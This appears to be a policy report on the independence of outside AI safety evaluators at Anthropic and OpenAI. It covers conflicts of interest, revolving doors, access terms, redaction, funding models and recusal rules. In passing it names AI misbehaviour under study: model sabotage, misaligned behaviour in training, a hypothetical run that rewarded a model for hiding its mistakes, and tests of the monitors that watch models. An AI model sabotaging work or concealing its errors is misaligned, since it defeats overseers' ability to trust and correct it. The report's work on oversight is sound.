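Critics most often mention loyalty to a former employer, but the evidence for it here is weak. Brundage and Cunningham left OpenAI with complaints. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. People who leave a developer satisfied mostly join another developer or start a company, while those who take a pay cut to join an evaluator are more likely to have fallen out with their employer or come to oppose its plans. Former developer staff who work at evaluators may therefore be biased against the companies they left, which could produce a finding of "crossed" on thin evidence.

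Hope of a future job is harder to see, because a CV lists only the jobs a person has already taken. The one confirmed example is the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic during the November assessment. Most evaluators could have such hopes, since METR recruits people who could otherwise work for a developer.

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer can have more money at stake than one who owns its shares. OpenAI's British staff cost it about $3 million each on average in 2025, and METR's top advertised salary is about $500,000. Over four years, the difference is $10 million. If an evaluator thinks a harsh verdict would cut her chance of a four-year job at the higher figure from 30% to 20%, the verdict would cost her an expected $1 million before tax. The former Anthropic researcher with 50,000 shares, in the earlier example, stood to lose $166,000 by her vote. The evaluator's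 loss is probably smaller than $1 million, because $3 million is an average cost rather than a typical offer. She could even gain, because a developer's safety team might want to hire the person who found the flaw in its report.

Inside knowledge improves a judgement, and outsiders have no easy substitute for it. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat that outsiders struggle to judge how fast research is progressing because most of it happens inside the companies. But people who work at a company also learn its assumptions. Someone who spent three years at Anthropic knows which of its internal measures tend to mislead, but may no longer notice when one is odd.

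A judge who recently worked for a rival has much of the knowledge needed to assess a company and little loyalty to it. She may dislike the company or own shares in its competitor, but a panel can balance those biases more easily than it can teach someone to read a training log.

### Evidence from other professions

Economists have studied people who move between judging companies and working for them, mostly in finance and government. Three studies are especially useful because they compare people's decisions before they moved against a benchmark. All three concern the hope of a future job, so they provide no direct evidence on loyalty to a past employer.

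*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, examined credit-rating analysts who left their agency to join a company they had rated. Two agencies often rate the same company, so the paper used the other agency's rating as a benchmark. If both agencies rate a company A, and the departing analyst's agency raises it to A+ shortly before she leaves while the other agency stays at A, the new gap suggests that she inflated the rating. The paper compared such gaps before and during the run-up to the move, a method called difference-in-differences. Departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings by an average of a fraction of a notch, which is one step on the rating scale, but did not inflate ratings of the other companies they covered. Market measures of the hiring companies' credit quality also showed that the inflated ratings had become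 less informative.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many later work for the law firms that argue applicants' cases. Across roughly a million decisions, examiners granted about 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them, depending on the statistical model. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them but did not, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Patents granted through this leniency later received fewer citations, a sign that they were worse.

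*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) civil cases over misleading accounts were on the whole tougher when the lawyers on them later left for private law firms. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 such cases between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected as a share of investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. They concluded that lawyers who wanted jobs at private firms worked harder to show what they could do, though they also found some signs of softer enforcement among lawyers based in Washington.

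### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The studies of analysts and examiners tested whether people favor a likely employer over others, while the SEC study tested whether people who later leave are tougher overall. An analyst could be excellent on forty companies and soft on the one she hopes to join, so both kinds of result could be true of her. The SEC result could also be explained by private firms hiring the best lawyers, who win bigger cases whether or not they want to leave.

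SEC lawyers and rating analysts also differ in who hires them later and in how easily outsiders can judge their work. An SEC lawyer's future employer is usually a law firm, which gains little from one lenient settlement with somebody else's client and a good deal from hiring a formidable litigator. The other side contests her work, and the result is public. A rating analyst's future employer is the company she rates, which borrows more cheaply if she is generous, and outsiders can't easily tell a generous rating from an honest disagreement.

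AI evaluation most resembles credit rating. In both, the company being assessed is also the assessor's likely employer, the judgement leaves wide room for discretion, and much of the evidence is private. Researchers can usually compare two agencies' credit ratings, but there is only one METR assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, so they would have no benchmark if they repeated the Cornaggia study on AI evaluators.

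Assessors, like SEC lawyers, may also improve their job prospects by being tough. METR's reputation comes from the criticisms it publishes. The developer sees the unredacted report, so it can recognise good work that the public cannot. Its safety staff may want to hire a tough assessor while its finance department would prefer a gentle one.

A bias of a fraction of a rating notch would not change whether most companies' bonds count as safe, but a bias of the size found among patent examiners would be large enough to decide the outcome when an estimate is close to a threshold. One indicator of Anthropic's pace came to 1.97, just under its threshold of two. A judge who shaded an estimate of 2.05 down by 5% would report 1.95 and put the company below the threshold. Nobody could distinguish that bias from honest uncertainty in the estimate.

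### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off period is a set time after a person leaves a job during which they may not take certain roles or decide certain matters. Most cooling-off rules for officials restrict what former officials may do for a new employer, and few stop them from taking the job.

| Who | How long | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| US federal officials | Permanent | Bans them from representing anyone before the government on a specific case they handled |
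| US officials who supervised a case in their last year | Two years | Same ban, for that case |
| Senior US officials | One year | Bans them from lobbying their old agency |
| Senior examiners of US banks | One year | Bans them from working for a bank they examined |
| UK senior civil servants | Up to two years | Requires permission for many outside jobs, often with conditions |
| Other UK civil servants | Normally one year | Same, in cases where the job raises a concern |
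| EU officials | Two years | Requires notice; the institution can forbid a job or attach conditions if it conflicts with recent work |
| Senior EU officials | One year | In principle bans them from lobbying their old institution on matters they were responsible for |

US rules would let a CAISI tester join a developer immediately after assessing its model, provided that she did not then argue its case to the government. Officials who come from a company must normally stay out of matters involving their former employer for a year. An order by President Biden extended this to two years for his political appointees, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

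The British rules depend heavily on persuasion. The committee that advised on senior appointments closed in October 2025, and the government passed its work to other bodies. In one of its last cases, the committee advised Sunak not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026.

The American rule for bank examiners, passed by Congress in 2004, fits AI evaluation best. It applies to examiners with continuing, broad responsibility for a particular bank, some of whom work in the bank's offices for years, much as an embedded evaluator works inside a developer. Accountants have a similar rule. If a company hires a member of its audit team as, say, its finance chief, the audit firm may not audit that company for a year. Congress adopted this rule after the collapse of Enron, whose chief accounting officer had come from its auditor, Arthur Andersen.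 The rule penalises the audit firm and the client rather than the person, so both have a reason to enforce it.

No comparable rule binds AI evaluators. METR's website summary of its conflict-of-interest policy does not mention a waiting period. Anthropic does not accept reviewers who hold its shares, which works as a crude cooling-off rule because most people who left recently still have some. The rule stops working once they can sell, which will happen sooner now that the company is listed on the stock market.

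### How long to wait

A waiting period long enough to weaken a judge's loyalty to a former employer also leaves their knowledge older, and knowledge of training methods probably loses much of its value in 12 to 18 months. Suppose 20 qualified people leave the frontier developers each year and each stays up to date for 18 months, so that 30 are usable as judges at any moment. If everyone must wait a year before judging any developer, only the 10 who left between 12 and 18 months ago are usable. If faster progress cuts the useful period to nine months, the same rule leaves nobody.

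| Wait before judging | Usable people if skill lasts 18 months | Usable people if skill lasts 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 |
| 3 months | 25 | 10 |
| 6 months | 20 | 5 |
| 12 months | 10 | 0 |

The figure of 20 is invented, and only the proportions matter. They overstate the damage a little, because skill fades gradually and people keep learning while they work at an evaluator.

Applying the rule only to a person's former employer avoids most of the loss. If a third of the 30 came from the company under assessment, a one-year bar on judging that company removes about seven people and leaves 23. Someone who has just left Anthropic can spend that year at METR assessing OpenAI, which keeps her knowledge current. Her views of a rival may not be neutral, but this wastes far less expertise than barring her from all assessments.

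How quickly a former employee's loyalty to a developer fades is unknown. If it lasts five years, a one-year waiting period achieves little. If she resents the company from the day she leaves, the waiting period protects the company more than the public. She also still has a financial interest in the company for as long as she holds its shares, so a waiting period can't replace a rule on selling them.

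Waiting periods after leaving an evaluator need different treatment, because the evaluator has no knowledge at stake once the person has gone. They make recruitment harder, since a young researcher may refuse a job at METR if it bars her from joining Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI for a year afterwards. A narrower rule would bar her only from companies she had assessed in the previous year, but METR has worked with all three, so she could still be barred from all of them.

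METR probably couldn't impose such a rule by contract, because it is in Berkeley and California law voids almost every agreement that stops employees from working for whom they like after they leave. It could instead pay people to wait, which employers in finance call garden leave. If 15% of the 27 technical staff on its late-November list, about four people, left each year and each received the top advertised salary of $503,116 for a year, this would cost about $2 million annually, less than 3% of the $71 million METR has raised. Leavers could still turn the money down and start at a developer the next week, and those with the largest offers would be the most likely to do so. Only a law like the one for bank examiners would bind them, and the legislature would have to decide whether a three-month visit as an embedded evaluator counts.

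## How evaluators depend on the companies they assess

An evaluator may not be independent of the developer it assesses, even if all its staff have sold their shares, waited out a cooling-off period and decided never to work for a developer. The developer decides whether the evaluators get access, which records they read, which employees they talk to and how much of the evidence they may publish. Sometimes it also pays them.

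In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control of the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three exercises in which national AI safety institutes tested models together. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model. In these cases, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the infrastructure had partial independence at most. The sample is small, and an African-language benchmark has little in common with an audit of Anthropic, but the distinction applies to both. METR chose its own methods at Anthropic, while Anthropic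 controlled the data and what METR could publish from it.

### Getting in

Evaluators usually need a company's invitation to assess it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without permission because anyone can download them. Testing a downloaded model doesn't work for assessing AI research automation, because the evidence is in the company's records and what its employees know.

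Companies invite evaluators on terms that vary from one assessment to the next. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR use its most capable internal model and see the model's unedited reasoning, and approved which private information METR could disclose. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR saw much more company data but did not use the unreleased models. METR had no right to access in either case and had to negotiate it.

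The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the terms of access can matter. OpenAI first gave the outside team two days on site. According to Reuters, this grew to six days over three visits, and the team received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A report based on the original two days would have relied on incomplete records. Mother Jones reports that the team consisted of two METR staff and one researcher from another nonprofit. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

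OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This is stronger evidence of dependence than anything METR's critics have found, because it comes from the evaluators themselves. OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone for this to happen. Readers know about the worry only because METR and Redwood disclosed it, and they can't tell which passages it changed.

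Developers also need evaluators, because a company that wants a credible outside verdict has very few organisations to ask. METR could therefore refuse poor terms and say publicly why. A small evaluator without METR's reputation would lose more by refusing, and its refusal would matter little to the company.

### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and Altman promised them "employee-like access".

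But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, at least towards some evaluators. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

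The field needs new evaluators, but under Anthropic's rule they start with less freedom than established ones. The distinction is understandable, because newcomers are more likely to misread the data. However, newcomers also have the most reason to write a gentle first report, since they hope to become trusted evaluators.

The companies mainly worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival, which is reasonable given how often people move between these organisations. The measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and limiting work at two companies at once. Staff would probably tell evaluators less in interviews if a company observer were present.

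### The agreements compared

Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies had already been running a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, so Accenture stands to lose more than an evaluation fee if it upsets Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were "critical" to an evaluator's usefulness. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it had not settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.

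OpenAI signed its agreements with four evaluators in the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The companies and the press have made some of the terms public:

| Evaluator | Duration | Team | Who picks the staff it can interview | Who can remove text | Who pays |
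|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | Not settled when announced | Anthropic, if it treats Faculty as a new evaluator | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Not reported | 6 | Not reported | METR decides what to publish, according to Anthropic | METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | 6 | OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI, for confidential information | Not reported |
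| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Interviews not among the access described | OpenAI, for confidential information | METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI, for confidential information | Not reported |

Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams.

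Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can query intermediate versions of models. Its access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material makes it look bad. Apollo can say which questions it could not assess.

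Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo finds no evidence of this in the records it can see, so it asks OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the claim. OpenAI also learns from the request that someone disclosed the information, and on a small team it may easily guess who.

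Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

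Altman's promise is hard to reconcile with these terms. Unlike employees, the assessors can't message someone on another team without asking permission. But few outsiders have ever been able to examine a frontier developer's source code, training data and unreleased models. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the November agreements go well beyond that. thezvi seems right both to welcome them as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to accept and to say that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

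The subjects of the four assessments matter even more for AI research automation, because an evaluator with complete editorial freedom still can't report on a question the company did not ask it to study. None of the four will estimate how much AI has sped up OpenAI's research. Apollo's assessment is about sabotage by models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of the systems that monitor models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. METR can set its own priorities within its assigned run, but OpenAI said in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

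METR's six researchers at Anthropic seem closest to having what the two chief executives promised, but Anthropic granted their access voluntarily and could presumably end it.

### What redaction did to METR's assessment

METR assessed Anthropic's research speed before this arrangement, under separate terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

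Most of the missing material was in the parts that matter most for Anthropic's threshold. Readers can follow much of the argument that benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but they cannot check most of the evidence for METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Nor can they check the analysis of whether a bottleneck will slow Anthropic down, which thezvi says Anthropic also redacted. Another specialist with access to the missing material might quickly find a flaw.

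According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic had not published exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said the company was still weighing it.

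The second reason for redaction is serious. If METR is right that AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how would be useful to every other developer, including careless ones. But this reason covers nearly everything a reader would want to see. The best evidence that AI caused a speed-up is a description of what AI did, which is also the best guide to copying it. Redaction will therefore most affect the evidence about whether AI caused the speed-up, even if the company doesn't want to hide an unwelcome answer.

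Two changes would reduce the loss without making a roadmap public. One is to show the full evidence to a second group of experts from outside the assessment, who also promise to keep it secret. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar, in which an oversight body receives the full report, experts settling a dispute receive the parts they need, and the public gets a structured statement of the results and their limits. The other is to put a time limit on redactions. If knowledge of training methods loses much of its value in 12 to 18 months, Anthropic could release most of the redacted evidence by the middle of 2028 with little harm to itself. That would be too late to affect a decision about the current models, but METR would know that other experts would eventually check its work.

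### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to explain things to them. Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been the main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

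Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said nobody told him what he was supposed to have said to METR or when, and nobody put anything in writing. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving that ability. In their open letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press.

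OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's fullest reply on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that, besides the policy violations, a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They agreed with the letter's point about keeping models possible to monitor. They did not say what the three had done, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

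Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator, particularly if the rule is vague and their job is to talk to outsiders about internal records. The researchers and OpenAI each have an obvious interest in their own version. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The company signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, which is evidence against that. But when OpenAI described METR's access, it listed models, training records and monitoring data, and did not mention conversations with staff.

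OpenAI has not explained what the three did wrong, so an employee who wants to help an evaluator can't tell which conversations are safe. Interviews like those METR held at Anthropic would probably be less useful at OpenAI now.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Two weeks before the dismissals, a group of evaluators and researchers had set out what they thought a credible arrangement required. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, six days after Amodei's proposal. Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI, and a member of METR's policy staff, all signing in a personal capacity. By October more than 200 researchers had signed. They ask for five things:

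1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. A frontier developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property and security, and only for a limited time.
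4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture conflicts with the first condition because the two companies have a joint business group. OpenAI's agreements partly meet the second, since it has invited four organisations. They fall well short of the fifth, because OpenAI controls the interviews and evaluators have no Slack access. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions meets much of the third condition, though no time limit on the redactions has been reported.

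Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in September, and in November his organisation agreed to let OpenAI approve which models, documents and researchers it may consult. He may have reasonably decided that limited access was better than none. But a developer can wait for an evaluator that accepts limited access, so the letter's conditions have little effect while they are voluntary.

The dismissals also exposed a gap in the conditions. The fourth protects evaluators from retaliation, but none of the five protects employees who talk to them. Those employees can lose their jobs, as Korbak did, which is a harsher penalty than an evaluator's loss of access.

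### Who should pay

Credit rating is the usual example of what can go wrong when the assessed party chooses and pays its assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues write that if one agency would not give a security the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to another that would. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top grades, investors relied on the grades, and both the securities and their ratings collapsed when the housing market did.

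Choosing among assessors distorts the result even when every assessor is honest. Suppose a company's research is really running at 2.2 times its old pace, which is over a threshold of two, and an honest evaluator's estimate typically misses by about 0.4 in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.4, with errors that follow a normal curve). One evaluator then has a 31% chance of reporting a figure below two by bad luck. If the company can ask several evaluators who make independent errors, and publish only the estimate it likes best, its chance of getting a figure below the threshold rises quickly:

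| Evaluators the company asks | Chance that at least one estimate is below two |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |

Developers that choose their own evaluators can pick a more accommodating one over a stricter one. Evaluators who lose business this way will notice, and some may become more accommodating themselves. Developers have limited choice today because so few organisations could estimate research speed at all, but a larger market would give them more. Enlarging the pool of evaluators without changing who picks them could therefore make verdicts less reliable.

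Donations let evaluators work without fees that might depend on their findings. But METR's refusal of payment did not stop Anthropic from redacting its report. Donors also have their own interests and may stop giving. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but computing credits from a provider as only partly so. By that standard, METR's funding for salaries is independent, but its testing is less so because it relies on free tokens from the companies.

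Kalkar and colleagues prefer a pooled fund that the law would require companies to pay into, in advance and on a sliding scale. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would govern it. Its administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each assessment. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating assessments and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The proposal draws on two American systems. Drug companies pay fees that support the government's review of their medicines, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. The second is only a partial precedent, since public companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves.

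Staffing a team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost little, about $18 million a year at the top of METR's advertised salary range, excluding computing and overheads. That is about 9% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in AI safety.

A voluntary version of the pool exists in another industry. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. The trust began with $130 million for six years. It holds the members' contracts, and Meta can't dismiss members. But the board depends on Meta to add money when the trust runs low. AI companies could set up such a trust together without waiting for Congress. It would be better than paying evaluators directly, though any company could stop contributing.

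Publicly funded evaluators take no money from the companies, and government testers can handle secrets that a nonprofit might not get to see. The drawbacks are changes of government and pay limits, which already make recruitment difficult. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, instead splits its costs between the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee of its scientists chooses the research and another reviews it.

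| Who pays | Example | Who picks the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture at Anthropic | The developer | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Donors | METR | The developer, by choosing whom to admit | Gifts can stop, and donors have interests too |
| All developers, through a compulsory pool | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | The fund's administrator | Needs a law |
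| Taxpayers | UK AISI and CAISI | The government | Pay limits and political change |

The compulsory pool looks best for judging research thresholds, because it is the only one of the four in which companies pay for the evaluator but don't choose it. The pool would achieve little without a legal right of entry, since a company could pay its fee and then show the evaluator almost nothing. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator list the information it needs before it starts, and that a neutral arbitrator make a binding decision if the company objects. They would also let an evaluator conclude that it has too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not pass by withholding records.

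Even then, the administrator needs more than one qualified evaluator to choose from. If METR remains the only organisation able to estimate research speed, it would get every assignment, and a second opinion would require hiring or training more people.

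## Disclosure, recusal and divestment rules

A panel that excluded everyone with a tie to an AI developer would have almost no members, so conflict-of-interest rules vary in strictness. The mildest require experts only to disclose their ties. Stricter rules require them to recuse themselves from decisions about the company concerned, or to sell their interest in it before serving. The strictest bar them from the panel.

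Nobody seems to have published figures on what the qualified experts own, so this section uses an invented pool to show how many people each rule removes. Suppose 30 outsiders could judge Anthropic's research. Seven hold Anthropic shares, and eight hold shares only in another developer. Four own no shares but have worked for Anthropic, have taken its money or live with someone who works there. Five more own no shares but have the same kind of link to another developer. The other six have no ties. Suppose also that four of the seven Anthropic shareholders and three of the eight other shareholders are able and willing to sell.

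| Rule | People removed | Left to judge Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every tie | 0 | 30 |
| Stand aside if you hold shares in the company under assessment | 7 | 23 |
| Sell all shares in developers or leave the pool | 8 | 22 |
| Have no past or present tie to the company under assessment | 11 | 19 |
| Have no past or present tie to any developer | 24 | 6 |

Requiring people to sell their holdings removes about as many judges from this pool as requiring them to recuse themselves, and it leaves 22 who can judge every developer. The last rule removes the most judges and tends to leave people who have never worked on a large training run.

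### Declaring a tie

Disclosure rules exclude few people from a panel, mainly those unwilling to publish their finances. Disclosure lets whoever appoints the panel see a candidate's ties in time to choose someone else, and it lets readers decide how much weight to give a verdict. Voluntary schemes usually start with disclosure. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. The AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

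How readers should use disclosed information is less clear. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had discussed a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment, but this doesn't show whether a reader should leave METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 alone or raise it to 2 or 2.3.

Experiments suggest that people who know about an adviser's conflict of interest don't correct for it enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser received advice from another volunteer, who could examine the jar more closely. The experimenters paid the guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the guesser's accuracy too, but paid others more the higher the guess. In one version, the guessers knew when their advisers earned more for higher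 guesses.

Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those who knew their conflict had been disclosed suggested about $24. Guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. They guessed less accurately and earned less than guessers who were not told, while their advisers earned more.

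Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that, having warned the listener, she is free to pursue her own interests. The first explanation requires the adviser to calculate, but the second could apply to a sincere expert.

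Judging a jar of coins is very different from assessing a company, and the volunteers were strangers with no reputation to lose. Later experiments that changed such conditions got different results. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish a biased adviser. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found no benefit or harm from disclosure.

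In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to have a conflict of interest. More advisers turned the conflict down when they knew that they would have to disclose it, or could choose to. This design is more relevant to choosing judges than the earlier experiment, in which advisers could not avoid the conflict and disclosure could affect only what they said.

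Disclosure should therefore work best before anyone appoints the judge. A former employee who has to publish her holdings in order to apply may sell them or not apply. If she first declares them in the appendix to a finished report, it's too late to do either, and she may already have slanted her advice as the coin advisers did. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, which is a small argument for having the appointing body publish the ties instead of the judge.

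Somebody also has to check the declarations. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, the accuracy of a declaration depends on the person making it and on whether journalists check it.

### Standing aside

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is the closest thing evaluators have to a common standard. Adan and colleagues describe it as covering whether an evaluator had enough access and resources, kept control of its own analysis and was open about its methods. It also requires an evaluator's staff to recuse themselves if they or their close family hold direct equity in the developer, according to Kalkar and colleagues. METR and Transluce have voluntarily used the standard, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological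 risks, voluntarily follows its own principles that expand on it.

Recusal keeps experts out of decisions in which they have a financial stake but lets them take part in others. In the hypothetical pool, the seven people with Anthropic shares can still judge OpenAI. But a rule that covers only direct equity misses stakes held through Alphabet or an index fund, and any rule limited to equity misses consulting fees, friendships and the hope of a job.

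Recusal is harder to enforce in an organisation as small as METR. Someone who stands aside from the Anthropic assessment but sits next to the person writing it will probably talk to them about it. The recused person may also be the one who left Anthropic most recently and knows most about its training methods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, can partly address this by inviting an expert with disqualifying ties to speak to a committee as a non-voting guest. A former Anthropic engineer could similarly explain to a panel how the company's internal measures work, as far as her confidentiality agreement allows, and then leave the room.

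Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules, an accounting firm is not independent of a client if anyone on the audit team owns even one share in it. The rule also covers the people who supervise the team, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and the immediate families of all these people. A junior accountant in another city who is not on the audit team may own the shares. Anthropic's policy on outside reviewers is similar. An AI evaluator could adopt a looser rule that bars only the people who lead and sign an assessment from owning shares, and requires everyone else to disclose theirs. This would exclude fewer experts, but it would let people with a stake do some of the analysis that the leaders rely on.

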